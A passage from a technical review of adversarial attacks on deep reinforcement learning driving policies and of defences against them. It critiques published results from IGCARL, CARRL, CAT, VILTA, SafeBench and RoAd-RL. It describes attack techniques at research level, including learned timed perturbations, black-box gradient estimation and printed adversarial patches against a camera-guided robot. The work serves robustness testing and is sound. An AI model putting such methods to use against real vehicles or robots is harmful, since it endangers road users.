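- The robust Sarsa (RS) attack first trains a new network to predict the finished policy's returns, and then uses that network to find harmful actions.

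The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, with ε at 0.05 for the Walker and 0.075 for the other two:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| RS | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

None of the first three attacks reduced the Walker's return by more than about 3%, but the RS attack reduced it by 80% with the same budget. The difference came from preparing the attack for the finished policy. A tester who had used only the first three attacks would have called the Walker robust.

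All of these attacks disturb the policy's observations at every step. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker that also decides when to act. It tests the attacker in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on an unprotected left turn, in which the car crosses the path of other traffic at a junction without signals. The driving policy observes its own speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only acceleration and braking.

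At each of up to 30 steps, the attacker receives the true observation, the driver's next action and the number of attacks it has left. It chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to induce. FGSM or PGD then calculates a change to the observation that should produce this acceleration. The attacker gets a reward only for a collision. If it were rewarded for reducing the driver's reward, it might learn to slow the car down instead, because the driver earns points for speed.

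Fan and colleagues trained attackers against four driving policies and ran 100 test episodes for each combination of attack and policy. Averaged over the policies, and over FGSM and PGD where the attack uses them, their results are:

| Attack | Episodes with a collision | Attacked steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0 |
| Random target acceleration at every step | 51% | 24.6 |
| Learned target at every step | 95% | 18.5 |
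| Learned target and timing | 93% | 2.6 |
| Learned timing, with direct control of the accelerator and brakes | 97% | 2.6 |

The timed attack caused almost as many collisions as the constant one while attacking only a seventh as many steps. Raising the maximum number of attacks from 5 to 10 made little difference. The attacker still used only about three, and its collision rate against one of the policies rose from 86% to 94%. In lighter traffic, the timed attack caused collisions in 64% to 84% of episodes.

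The paper also claims a gain of more than 130% in "attack efficiency" over the constant attack. This score multiplies the collision rate by e^(−0.05 × number of attacked steps), so most of the gain comes from attacking fewer steps. The penalty reflects how easily an attack might escape notice, but it doesn't measure safety, because a crash is as serious after 18 false observations as after three.

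In the last row of the table, changing the observation worked almost as well as taking over the accelerator and brakes, so the attacker could apparently make the car do nearly anything at the moments it chose. This raises a doubt about the budget, the limit Fan and colleagues set on the size of each change. They did not report it, so a reader cannot tell whether the policies failed because of an error of 50 centimetres or 20 metres.

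They also describe the attack as black-box, but FGSM and PGD both need gradients, which in a black-box attack would have to come from a surrogate model. This matters little to a developer testing a policy, who already has its code.

Learned attackers can be hard to train because most episodes contain only a few moments when an attack can cause a crash. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, first trained a model to imitate successful attacks and then used it to guide the attacker. They report more collisions and steadier training than with earlier methods. A learned attacker may therefore fail to cause a crash because it was poorly trained rather than because the driver is robust.

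### Patterns beside the road and a test on a robot

An attacker who can place an object at the roadside doesn't need to break into the car. Buddareddygari and colleagues tried this in CarRacing, a simple game viewed from above. The policy receives the last four images of the track and chooses the steering, throttle and brakes. They fixed a 25-by-30-pixel rectangle to the ground and searched for a pattern on it that would bring the car to a place they chose within 25 steps.

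One pattern has to work throughout the drive, although it appears at a different position and angle in each frame. The team therefore trained a second network to predict the next image from the current image and action. They used this network to calculate how changing the pattern would alter the whole sequence of actions, and adjusted the pattern to bring the final image closer to the target.

The pattern worked in all three scenes tested, in which the undisturbed car would have gone straight, left or right. The car reached the chosen place, though not always facing the intended way. Random patterns in the same rectangle hardly changed its path, so the car was not merely reacting to an unfamiliar object. The attack was weaker when part of the pattern was out of view. The attacker knew the policy fully and could change each pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows almost any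 picture. A real car would see a billboard from the side and in changing light, which would make the attack harder than it is with a flat pattern in a game.

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also tested attacks on a physical robot and showed how to attack a policy without access to its internals. The attacker estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one input value at a time and measuring how the output changes, which takes two queries per value. An input of 26 numbers takes 52 queries, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 20,000 for every frame, too many for a moving vehicle.

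Pan and colleagues reduced the work by testing a random selection of pixels and then only the neighbours of those that had a strong effect, and by reusing a change calculated for one frame on the similar frames that followed. For the physical test, they printed a patch and placed it in the surroundings of a toy robot that navigates by camera. They report that the attack worked despite inaccurate printing and different viewing angles, and they believe it was the first on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning. The test shows that the method can work with a printed object as well as in simulation, but a toy robot's surroundings are far simpler than a car's, and a wrong turn does much less harm.

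*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes attacks on the environment's physical properties rather than the observation, and treats them as a separate family. On a road, the equivalent would be unexpected ice. The policy observes everything correctly, but the same action has a different result. Robustness to one family of attacks should not be taken as evidence of robustness to the other.

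### Training a driver under attack

Adversarial training, the obvious defence, has the policy practise under attack, which can prevent it from learning the task. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps of their Hopper robot, it never learned to walk properly, and its return without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174.

They instead trained on true observations and added a penalty based on the theorem about action probabilities. For each state, they estimated the largest change in action that any observation within the budget could cause, and trained the policy to keep this change small. Hopper's return under the strongest attack was then 1,403, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO, but this was still 60% below its return of 3,523 without an attack. Humanoid's return fell from 6,624 to 6,074.

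Two more recent studies apply adversarial training to driving. Both are largely by the group behind *Less is More* and use the same left turn in SUMO and the same kind of observations. They share six baselines: the standard algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3; SAC-Lag and FNI, which are designed to avoid unsafe actions but assume correct observations; and DARRL, which trains under attacks calculated one step at a time.

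### IGCARL

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents IGCARL, which trains a driver and an attacker together. The attacker can disturb the driver's observations at every step and gets a reward only for collisions, so it can learn a series of small changes that leads to a crash several steps later. Two constraints keep the driver's training stable. One limits the collision risk of the actions the driver chooses from true observations, and the other keeps its actions under attack close to those it would take without an attack, much like the penalty that Zhang and colleagues used.

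The team tested each policy in 200 episodes. Success means reaching the target lane without a collision, and the table gives success rates in per cent:

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
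| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

According to the abstract, IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9%. This is the relative gain at ε = 0.05, where IGCARL's success rate was 87.17% and DARRL's was 68.17%, a difference of 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.03, the relative gain is 30.1%, or 17 points. The claim doesn't hold at ε = 0.01, where SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL all did slightly better than IGCARL. DARRL's result at ε = 0.03 varied by about 23 points in either direction, more than the gap between the two methods. When the team changed the amount of traffic, IGCARL's lead at ε = 0.05 shrank to about 10%.

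In the table, DARRL and IGCARL both did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack on the same policy can't do less damage at 0.05. Either the attacker at 0.05 was weaker than it could have been, or the columns show different policies, each trained for its own budget. If the attacker was weaker, the 87.2% overstates how well IGCARL would withstand the worst attack.

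A policy that barely reacts to a single false observation can still crash after a series of them, so simpler tests can overstate its robustness. When Fan and colleagues changed single observations along the gradient, TD3's actions shifted less than those of any other baseline, but its success rate under the planned attack was about 5% or lower at the two larger budgets.

### CARRL

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, present CARRL, which trains the driver against a timed attacker limited to five of the 30 steps. Since so few training steps contain an attack, the team stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. Driver and attacker take turns learning, so that each has to deal with the other's latest version. The team trained every method with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy in 500 episodes. These are the success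 rates in per cent, with the average speed without attacks:

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 89.2 | 43.0 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 87.3 | 42.3 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 12.76 |
| SAC-Lag | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 100 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 12.7 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 12.73 |
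| CARRL | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 | 10.98 |

At ε = 0.07, CARRL succeeded in 61.33% of episodes and SAC-Lag, the best baseline, in 38.67%. The abstract reports this difference of 22.66 percentage points as "at least 22.66%" fewer collisions. Calculated as a relative gain, as in IGCARL, the improvement in success would be 59%. Elsewhere the paper pairs CARRL's collision rate of 3.67% at ε = 0.03 with a reduction of 46.1%, again meaning percentage points, at ε = 0.05.

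CARRL drives 15% slower than PPO even without an attack. At the maximum braking of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from PPO's average speed and 7.9 metres from CARRL's. The difference of about 3 metres matches the full shift that ε = 0.03 allows on the 100-metre scale. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed a reasonable trade-off for safety, and it may be. But the test can't show whether CARRL has learned to handle false observations or only to drive slowly. The team could have checked this by training PPO with a speed limit that lowered its average to CARRL's 11 m/s.

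A similar question arises in their test against an attacker that disturbs every step, where they compared CARRL with a version trained under such constant attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, like the paper's other comparisons, the share of episodes that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL. A car that waits at the junction until time runs out is safer than one that crashes, but in real traffic it would block the road.

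Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL among their baselines, and comparing the two studies' tables does not show whether CARRL is better. At ε = 0.05, DARRL succeeded in 68.2% of episodes against IGCARL's constant attacker and in 42.2% against CARRL's attacker, which could disturb only five steps. Even without an attack, DARRL succeeded in 98.5% of episodes in one study and 81.7% in the other. The baseline policies evidently differ between the studies, and the attackers probably differ in strength too.

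### Which attacker did the defence face?

Both defences trained the driver against an attacker that was learning at the same time. This is better than training against a fixed attack, but it does not guarantee a hard final test, because the attacker may have specialised in weaknesses the driver no longer has. A new attacker, trained only after the driver has stopped learning, might find other weaknesses.

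Neither team reports whether it trained a new attacker against each finished policy. The attack does adapt to some extent, because its last stage uses the policy under test to calculate the change to the observation. But the attacker chooses the target acceleration, and in CARRL also when to attack, based on its earlier training. *Less is More* trained its attackers against the same policies it tested them on.

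The method used to calculate each change may also miss more damaging ones. Both teams use 50 steps of ε/50, starting from the true observation, so a value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all 50 steps go in the same direction. If the first ten go the wrong way, the remaining 40 can move the value only 60% of the way from its true value to the opposite edge. Larger steps or several random starting points would give the attacker a better chance of finding the more damaging changes.

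Attacks computed on another policy can make a defence look stronger than it is, and they are also used in training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which applies Zhang and colleagues' penalty to robots moving on a grid, computes its training attacks on a frozen older policy, so the attacks don't change as the new policy improves.

A tester can answer the question by freezing the defended policy, training several new attackers against it from different random starts, and reporting the most damaging one. The RS attack on the Walker shows how large the difference can be. Until someone does this for IGCARL and CARRL, their success rates apply only to the attackers in these studies, and a stronger attacker with the same budget could lower them.

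## Testing a policy against hostile traffic

A policy can receive a correct observation at every step and still crash because another driver does something dangerous. To test for this, researchers leave the sensor data unchanged and add a hostile vehicle to the simulator. These tests are closer to everyday danger than attacks on the observation, because a hostile driver doesn't need access to the car's software and careless drivers also cut in or brake suddenly.

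### Training a hostile driver

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed training a hostile driver by reinforcement learning and using it as a benchmark. The adversary could try to hit the tested car, make it hit something else, or push it off its path by exploiting its evasive moves. For a direct hit, the adversary's reward at each step was

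R = 200 × (1 during a collision, otherwise 0) − distance between the cars

The distance term raises the adversary's reward from −30 to −20 when it closes the gap to the car from 30 metres to 20. Without this term, the adversary would learn nothing until it hit the car by chance.

Behzadan and Munir tried this in TORCS, a racing simulator, on a car trained by reinforcement learning and on one with a conventional controller. The adversary took 51.31 seconds on average to hit the learned driver and 22.44 seconds to hit the conventional one. They concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions, but a faster car would also take longer to catch. The adversary's total reward was higher against the learned driver (15,400 compared with 13,900). It can earn at most 200 per step, so it must have spent about 70 steps or more in contact with each car. The totals therefore partly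 measure how long it kept ramming.

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, compared two rewards at a T-junction in CARLA. Both paid the adversary for progress, speed and leaving the road, but only one also paid it for collisions. They trained each adversary against one of two camera-driven cars, tested it against both, and then retrained the cars with the adversary present. The table gives the percentage of each test episode that the cars spent in error, averaged over 50 episodes:

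| Test | Car 1: hitting cars | Car 2: hitting cars | Car 1: off the road | Car 2: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
| Adversary paid for collisions | 19 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| Same adversary, after retraining | 26 | 39 | 4 | 21 |
| Adversary not paid for collisions | 55 | 40 | 91 | 97 |
| Same adversary, after retraining | 8 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The adversary that received no reward for collisions caused more of them than the collision-seeking adversary, because its odd driving led the two cars to hit each other. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since episodes with the collision-seeking adversary stopped early after a collision. Retraining the cars against the collision-seeking adversary made collisions with cars more frequent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars usually could not recover from deliberate hits and so did not learn to avoid them.

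Retraining against the other adversary worked much better, but the retrained cars were tested only with that adversary present. The original cars had never hit another car without it, and the study doesn't show whether this was still true after retraining.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s with a barrier on its right. A vehicle directly alongside, one metre to the left, swerves towards it at 2 m/s and makes contact after half a second. Even if the car brakes immediately at 7.6 m/s², it falls back less than a metre, far too little to get clear. An adversary rewarded only for collisions receives the same reward for this crash as for one that an alert driver would have avoided, and this crash is easier to cause.

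The policy also learns very little from such crashes. If braking, steering and doing nothing all end in the same penalty, it can only learn to stay away from other vehicles altogether. For example, *CAT* (2023), which generates dangerous traffic during training, reports that simpler rule-based attacks produced over-cautious policies that completed less of their routes.

One remedy is to limit what the adversary may do. In *ARC* (2021), the adversary drives ahead of the tested car and receives more reward as the gap between them shrinks. Limits on its actions and position are meant to keep every collision preventable. For instance, if two cars travel at 15 m/s with equally good brakes, a following driver who reacts within half a second needs a gap of 7.5 metres. If the adversary always starts at least that far ahead and cannot brake harder than the follower, any crash is the follower's mistake.

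Another approach is to penalise unrealistic driving. *CAT* chooses among paths from a motion-prediction model by multiplying the probability that a driver would take each path by the probability that it would cause a crash. A path that a driver would take 5% of the time, with a 30% chance of a crash, scores 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. A path that is certain to cause a crash, but that a driver would take only 0.1% of the time, scores 0.001. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) checks realism by measuring the adversary's acceleration and steering and by sorting its collisions into ten types.

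A crash can be unavoidable even when the other vehicles behave realistically, for example if a tired driver drifts across the centre line. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether a crash is avoidable by replaying each generated scenario with an expert driver that knows exactly where the other vehicles will go. They count a scenario as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then fine-tune the generator to produce solvable scenarios more often.

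Fine-tuning reduced unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, while the average closest approach stayed at about 0.58 seconds from a collision. The percentages in the paper imply about 15,360 scenarios, or 32 for each of its 480 traffic scenes, so the check apparently included the scenes used for fine-tuning. Only 4% of scenarios were unsolvable before fine-tuning, but the share could be higher among those a training method picks for their high collision risk.

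This test is generous because the expert knows in advance what the other vehicle will do. It may start braking before that vehicle shows any sign of swerving, which a real driver could not do. The expert also follows fixed rules, so a better driver might avoid a crash that the expert does not.

### SafeBench

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, built a common set of dangerous scenarios so that researchers could compare policies on the same ones. They took eight pre-crash situations from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, such as an unprotected left turn, and set each on ten routes in CARLA. Four generators then produced 3,140 scenarios. The team trained policies in random normal traffic and scored them from 0 to 1 on a mixture of safety, progress and smoothness:

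| Policy | Normal traffic | Dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |

SAC came first in normal traffic and last in the dangerous scenarios, so a tester can't infer one ranking from the other. Xu and colleagues see this as a trade-off, but PPO scored only 0.014 less than SAC in normal traffic and 0.125 more in the dangerous scenarios, while DDPG did badly in both. Four policies are also too few to establish a trade-off.

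The collision rates in the dangerous scenarios (60% for PPO, 78% for TD3 and 83% for SAC) are a poor guide to how often these policies would crash on a road. The team kept only the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two of the four algorithms had crashed, so the average collision rate on those scenarios in the selection trial had to be at least 50%.

The policies in the table also received just four numbers: the distance to the next route point, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and a signal for a vehicle in front. None of these would reveal a vehicle approaching from the side at a junction. An expert with full information might easily avoid a crash with that vehicle, so whether a crash is avoidable depends on what the driver can observe.

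### VILTA and other language-model generators

Several recent generators use language models to suggest dangers that may be missing from recorded traffic. *ChatScene* (2024) turns written descriptions into simulated scenarios, and reports that training on them reduced collisions by a further 9% compared with the best earlier method. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VILTA*, a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, changes the hostile vehicle's path directly:

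1. Fixed rules select the nearest vehicle within a set radius and a manoeuvre that suits its position, such as sudden braking if it is ahead in the same lane.
2. The software predicts an ordinary path for that vehicle from its current motion and the road map.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a view of the scene from above and edits the path to make it more dangerous.
4. The software smooths the result and makes sure that a real vehicle could drive it.

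Editing mattered because paths that Gemini wrote from scratch came no closer to the tested car than ordinary ones. The last step ensures the hostile vehicle's movement is physically possible, but VILTA does not check whether the tested car can escape.

Chen and colleagues trained their policy in one CARLA town and tested it in three. They compared it with CAT and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards but doesn't train against hostile traffic. The table gives crash rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

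| Town | Hostile: VLM-RL | Hostile: CAT | Hostile: VILTA | Normal: VLM-RL | Normal: CAT | Normal: VILTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 50 | 13 | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| 2 (training) | 57 | 73 | 50 | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 | 50 | 47 | 40 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Average | 48 | 57 | 34 | 25 | 29 | 21 |

VILTA's policy had the lowest crash rate in hostile traffic in every town, but it had trained against the same kind of adversary.

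### Does the training help in ordinary traffic?

In normal traffic, VILTA's average crash rate is only four points lower than VLM-RL's, and in the town where VILTA was trained it is higher. The standard deviation between training runs was 6 to 17 points for these two methods, so three runs cannot establish such a small gain. The comparison also depends on the measure used. Averaged over the three towns, CAT had 1.6 collisions per kilometre in normal traffic, VILTA 4.8 and VLM-RL 6.0. All three policies crashed in at least a fifth of trips in normal traffic on average, so even a clear improvement might not carry over to a system that already drives well.

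Two other studies found larger benefits. *CAT* trained on 400 recorded scenes and tested on another 100. It reduced the crash rate by 6.46% in recorded traffic and by 15.18% in traffic generated to be dangerous, compared with training on the recordings alone. If these are percentage points, the reduction in recorded traffic is about six fewer crashes in the 100 test scenes. *LLM-attacker* (2025), which uses language models to generate its scenarios, reports about half as many collisions as training on recordings alone, in both recorded and dangerous traffic. Mei and colleagues also report fewer collisions in both kinds of traffic with their solvable scenarios.

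Retraining on generated scenarios can therefore reduce crashes in recorded traffic, at least in simulation, which is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond the adversary used in training. But the recorded vehicles follow fixed paths, so one may hit a tested car that slows down where the human driver did not. *Adv-BMT* (2025) also tests its retrained policies on 100 unmodified scenes and 100 generated collision scenes. Testing on both can reveal a policy that has become better at surviving attacks but worse at ordinary driving.

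The amount of hostile traffic in training also matters, and too much can make a policy worse at handling attacks. When Chen and colleagues used one hostile scenario for every two normal ones, their policy crashed in 50% of hostile tests and 27% of normal ones. With one for every four, the rates fell to 27% and 20%.

A lower crash rate in hostile scenarios is worth little if those scenarios are rare and ordinary driving gets worse. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of one safety-critical situation every 30,000 miles. If a policy crashes in 60% of these, it has two such crashes per 100,000 miles. Halving the rate prevents one of them, but one extra crash caused by unnecessary braking over the same distance would cancel the benefit. To make this calculation for a real car, a tester would need to know how often each generated scenario occurs on the road.

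A policy can also score well on collision counts by not driving at all. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), policies trained with the algorithms A2C and IMPALA had no collisions because they stood still. A tester should therefore report route completion alongside the collision rate.

### Changing the adversary

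Training against one adversary may not protect a policy from another. Under VILTA's attacks, the CAT-trained policy crashed more often than VLM-RL in two of the three towns, even though VLM-RL had no training against hostile traffic. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues had to adapt CAT to a different simulator and collect new data for it, and their version may be weaker than the original.

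An adversary that causes collisions at one junction can also be harmless at another. In their benchmark, Sharif and Marijan trained adversaries with seven algorithms and tested them at two junctions. One car they tested used a policy trained with the A3C algorithm. At a four-way junction, the adversary trained with PPO made this car spend 35% of the episode in collisions with other vehicles, while the one trained with IMPALA caused no collisions. At a T-junction, the PPO adversary caused none and the IMPALA adversary 15%. A tester who had used only the PPO adversary at the T-junction would have missed the car's weakness there.

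Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, found similar gaps outside driving. In a game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, a blocker trained with an earlier method collapsed on the ground and failed to stop the runner. Zheng and colleagues also rewarded their blocker for exploring unfamiliar situations, and it learned to intercept the runner, succeeding in 83.91% of games. In separate tests that altered a robot's observations, a defence against one version of their attack could fail against another.

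## Running the policy test and counting failures

A test's result depends on the attack, how many episodes the policy drives, and what the tester counts. *RoAd-RL*, a software library by Adithya Mohan and two colleagues in Ingolstadt, Germany, automates most of this testing. The benchmark they published using it is a useful example because several of its results look suspicious.

The procedure has six steps:

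1. Train the policy, then freeze it.
2. Measure its return and collision rate without an attack.
3. Choose several budgets, including zero, and random seeds that fix how each episode starts. Reusing the same seeds at every budget makes it less likely that a change in the result comes from easier traffic.
4. Run every attack at every budget.
5. Add each defence, and test it without an attack as well as with one.
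6. Report the mean return, the worst episodes, the safety violations and the curve of return against ε.

Mohan and colleagues trained policies with the algorithms PPO, SAC and DQN. DQN estimates the return of each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used two environments. In LunarLander, the policy lands a small spacecraft using eight numbers as its observation. In highway-v0, a simplified motorway, it receives 25 numbers about its own car and the nearest vehicles.

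The policy test combined the six policies with four attack settings (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack) and eight defence settings, for 192 configurations. JSMA changes only the few inputs that most influence the policy. Each configuration ran for 40 episodes with each of three seeds at each of five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 600 episodes. The seeds varied the episodes but not the training, so each algorithm had only one trained policy per environment. A second training run might rank the algorithms differently.

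### What the mean return hides

Suppose a car earns one point per second in a 28-second episode, and a collision ends the episode early. Of 40 episodes, 38 earn the full 28 points and two end in a crash after nine seconds. The mean return is 27.05, only 3.4% below a perfect driver's, even though one episode in 20 ends in a crash.

Two other measures reveal the crashes. The first is the collision rate, which is 5%. The second is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst x% of episodes, where the tester chooses x. Here it is 9 points for the worst 5% and 18.5 for the worst 10%. The worst 5% of 40 episodes is only two episodes, so a reliable CVaR takes many more episodes than a reliable mean.

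The *RoAd-RL* library can calculate CVaR and safety violations, but the paper's benchmark table gives only a score based on mean return. Its DQN policy kept 96.9% of its clean score on highway-v0 under FGSM. The 3.1% loss could come from slightly slower driving or from a crash in every twentieth trip.

### The area under the return-against-ε curve

To summarise several budgets in one number, a tester plots the mean return against ε and measures the area under the curve (AUC). Mohan and colleagues divide this by the area for the policy without an attack, so 1 means no loss. Suppose the results are:

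| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 4 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is

0.005 × 20 + 0.005 × 19 + 0.015 × 15 + 0.025 × 8 = 0.62

Without an attack, the area under the return curve would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the score is 0.62. But at the largest budget, ε = 0.05, the policy loses 80% of its return. The budgets are those used in *RoAd-RL*, and their spacing gives the result at ε = 0.05 only a quarter of the weight in the score.

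The score also depends on where the reward's designer sets zero. If every episode earned 20 extra points whatever the policy did, the same driving would score 1.62/2 = 0.81. Scores from environments with different rewards are therefore hard to compare, and a tester should publish the curve along with the area.

### When the defence does the damage

The table gives the scores under PGD. "Smoothing" averages the last three observations, "squeezing" rounds each number to one of 16 levels, and "clipping" limits unusual values. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one that seemed normal.

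| Policy | No defence | Smoothing | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| highway-v0, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| highway-v0, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
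| highway-v0, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

On LunarLander, PGD reduced SAC's score to 0.590 and smoothing raised it to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss. Clipping and the detector lowered the score far more than the attack did. On highway-v0, the attacks had no measurable effect on SAC, so its losses in the other columns must come almost entirely from the defences.

Smoothing nearly halved SAC's score on highway-v0, despite the abstract's claim that it performs consistently well. One likely reason is that smoothing delays the observations. If another car moves at constant speed, the average of its last three positions is where it was one step earlier. The detector may fail in a similar way. After it replaces an observation with an old one, the true situation keeps changing, so the next true observation may look even more suspicious.

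Even the success of smoothing needs to be checked against an attack designed to get past it. In *RoAd-RL*, the attack receives the observation and the policy but not the defence, so it calculates its changes as if there were no smoothing. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could repeat the same change for three steps, and the average would then contain it at full strength.

### Reading suspicious results

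PPO scores exactly 1.000 on highway-v0 in all 21 published combinations of attack and defence. If the changed observations had altered even a few actions in those thousands of episodes, at least one score should have moved slightly. A policy that ignores its input and always does the same thing, such as slowing down, would produce these scores, but this explanation is an inference because the paper doesn't list the actions. A software error that passed the original observation to the policy would also produce them. A fault in the attack's gradients can't be the whole explanation, since smoothing and rounding change the observation without using gradients. The tester can check whether the policy uses its observations by replacing them all with zeros. If the return stays the same, the policy isn't using them, and its score doesn't measure robustness.

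Mohan and colleagues point out that PPO's scores above 1 on LunarLander come from a weak baseline. In training, PPO's best average over 200 episodes was 122.5 points, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Random changes can improve a poor policy by accident. Dividing by a small clean return also exaggerates every difference, which probably explains the −16.4. With a clean return of 122.5, that score would mean an average of about −2,000 points, whereas by far the worst score for DQN or SAC, the detector's −2.019 for DQN, corresponds to about −550 points on DQN's best training average. PPO's clean return during the test was therefore probably much lower than 122.5.

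The same ε also allows different amounts of change for different policies. Mohan and colleagues used the maximum norm for policies that choose from a list of actions and the Euclidean norm for those with continuous controls, such as SAC. With 25 inputs and ε = 0.05, the maximum norm lets the attacker change every input by 0.05, for a total Euclidean change of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. The Euclidean norm limits the total to 0.05, or 0.01 per input if the attacker spreads it evenly. On highway-v0, SAC therefore faced an attack only a fifth as large as DQN's, so its score of 1.004 doesn't show that it is more robust. On LunarLander, the imbalance strengthens the result, because SAC lost more than DQN under PGD even though its attacker was allowed less change.

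FGSM did more damage than PGD to the LunarLander DQN policy, with scores of 0.793 and 0.848 respectively. The paper suggests that one gradient step is enough to change the policy's decision, which may explain why FGSM works but not why PGD's ten steps work less well. One possible reason is PGD's step size of ε/10. As with the small steps used against IGCARL and CARRL, PGD uses the full budget for an input only if every step goes the same way, while FGSM always uses it. Another possible reason is that both attacks maximise the policy's loss, which measures how far its output moves from its original choice, and a different action isn't always worse.

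Any of these signs suggests that an attack is too weak:

- Random noise of the same size does as much harm.
- One step does more harm than many.
- A larger budget does less harm than a smaller one.
- The policy still performs well when the budget is large enough to replace the observation completely.

No attack on highway-v0 reduced an undefended policy's clean score by more than 3.1%. In the left-turn tests by Wei and colleagues, PPO's success rate fell to 12.7% at the same nominal ε. Their attacker had learned to cause collisions, and a left turn leaves less room for error than motorway driving. A tester who had used only highway-v0 could easily have concluded that such policies are robust.

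### No collisions in 40 episodes

A policy that never crashes in a test may still crash fairly often. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of seeing no collisions in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
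|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 episodes, 3/n is a good approximation. The 600 episodes per configuration in *RoAd-RL* cover five budgets, so each budget has only 120. Even if none of those had ended in a collision, the policy might still crash in one episode out of 40.

Small numbers of collisions are just as uncertain. Two collisions in 40 episodes is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. Comparing two conditions takes even more episodes: a tester needs about 430 with a defence and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the defence halves the collision rate from 10% to 5%. *RoAd-RL* gives no margins of error, so the LunarLander DQN policy's rise from 0.793 to 0.805 with smoothing under FGSM could be due to chance.

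These limits apply to one trained policy, in one simulator, under the attack the tester used. More episodes narrow the uncertainty about that attack but don't rule out a more damaging one.

### Proving a limit instead of searching for failures

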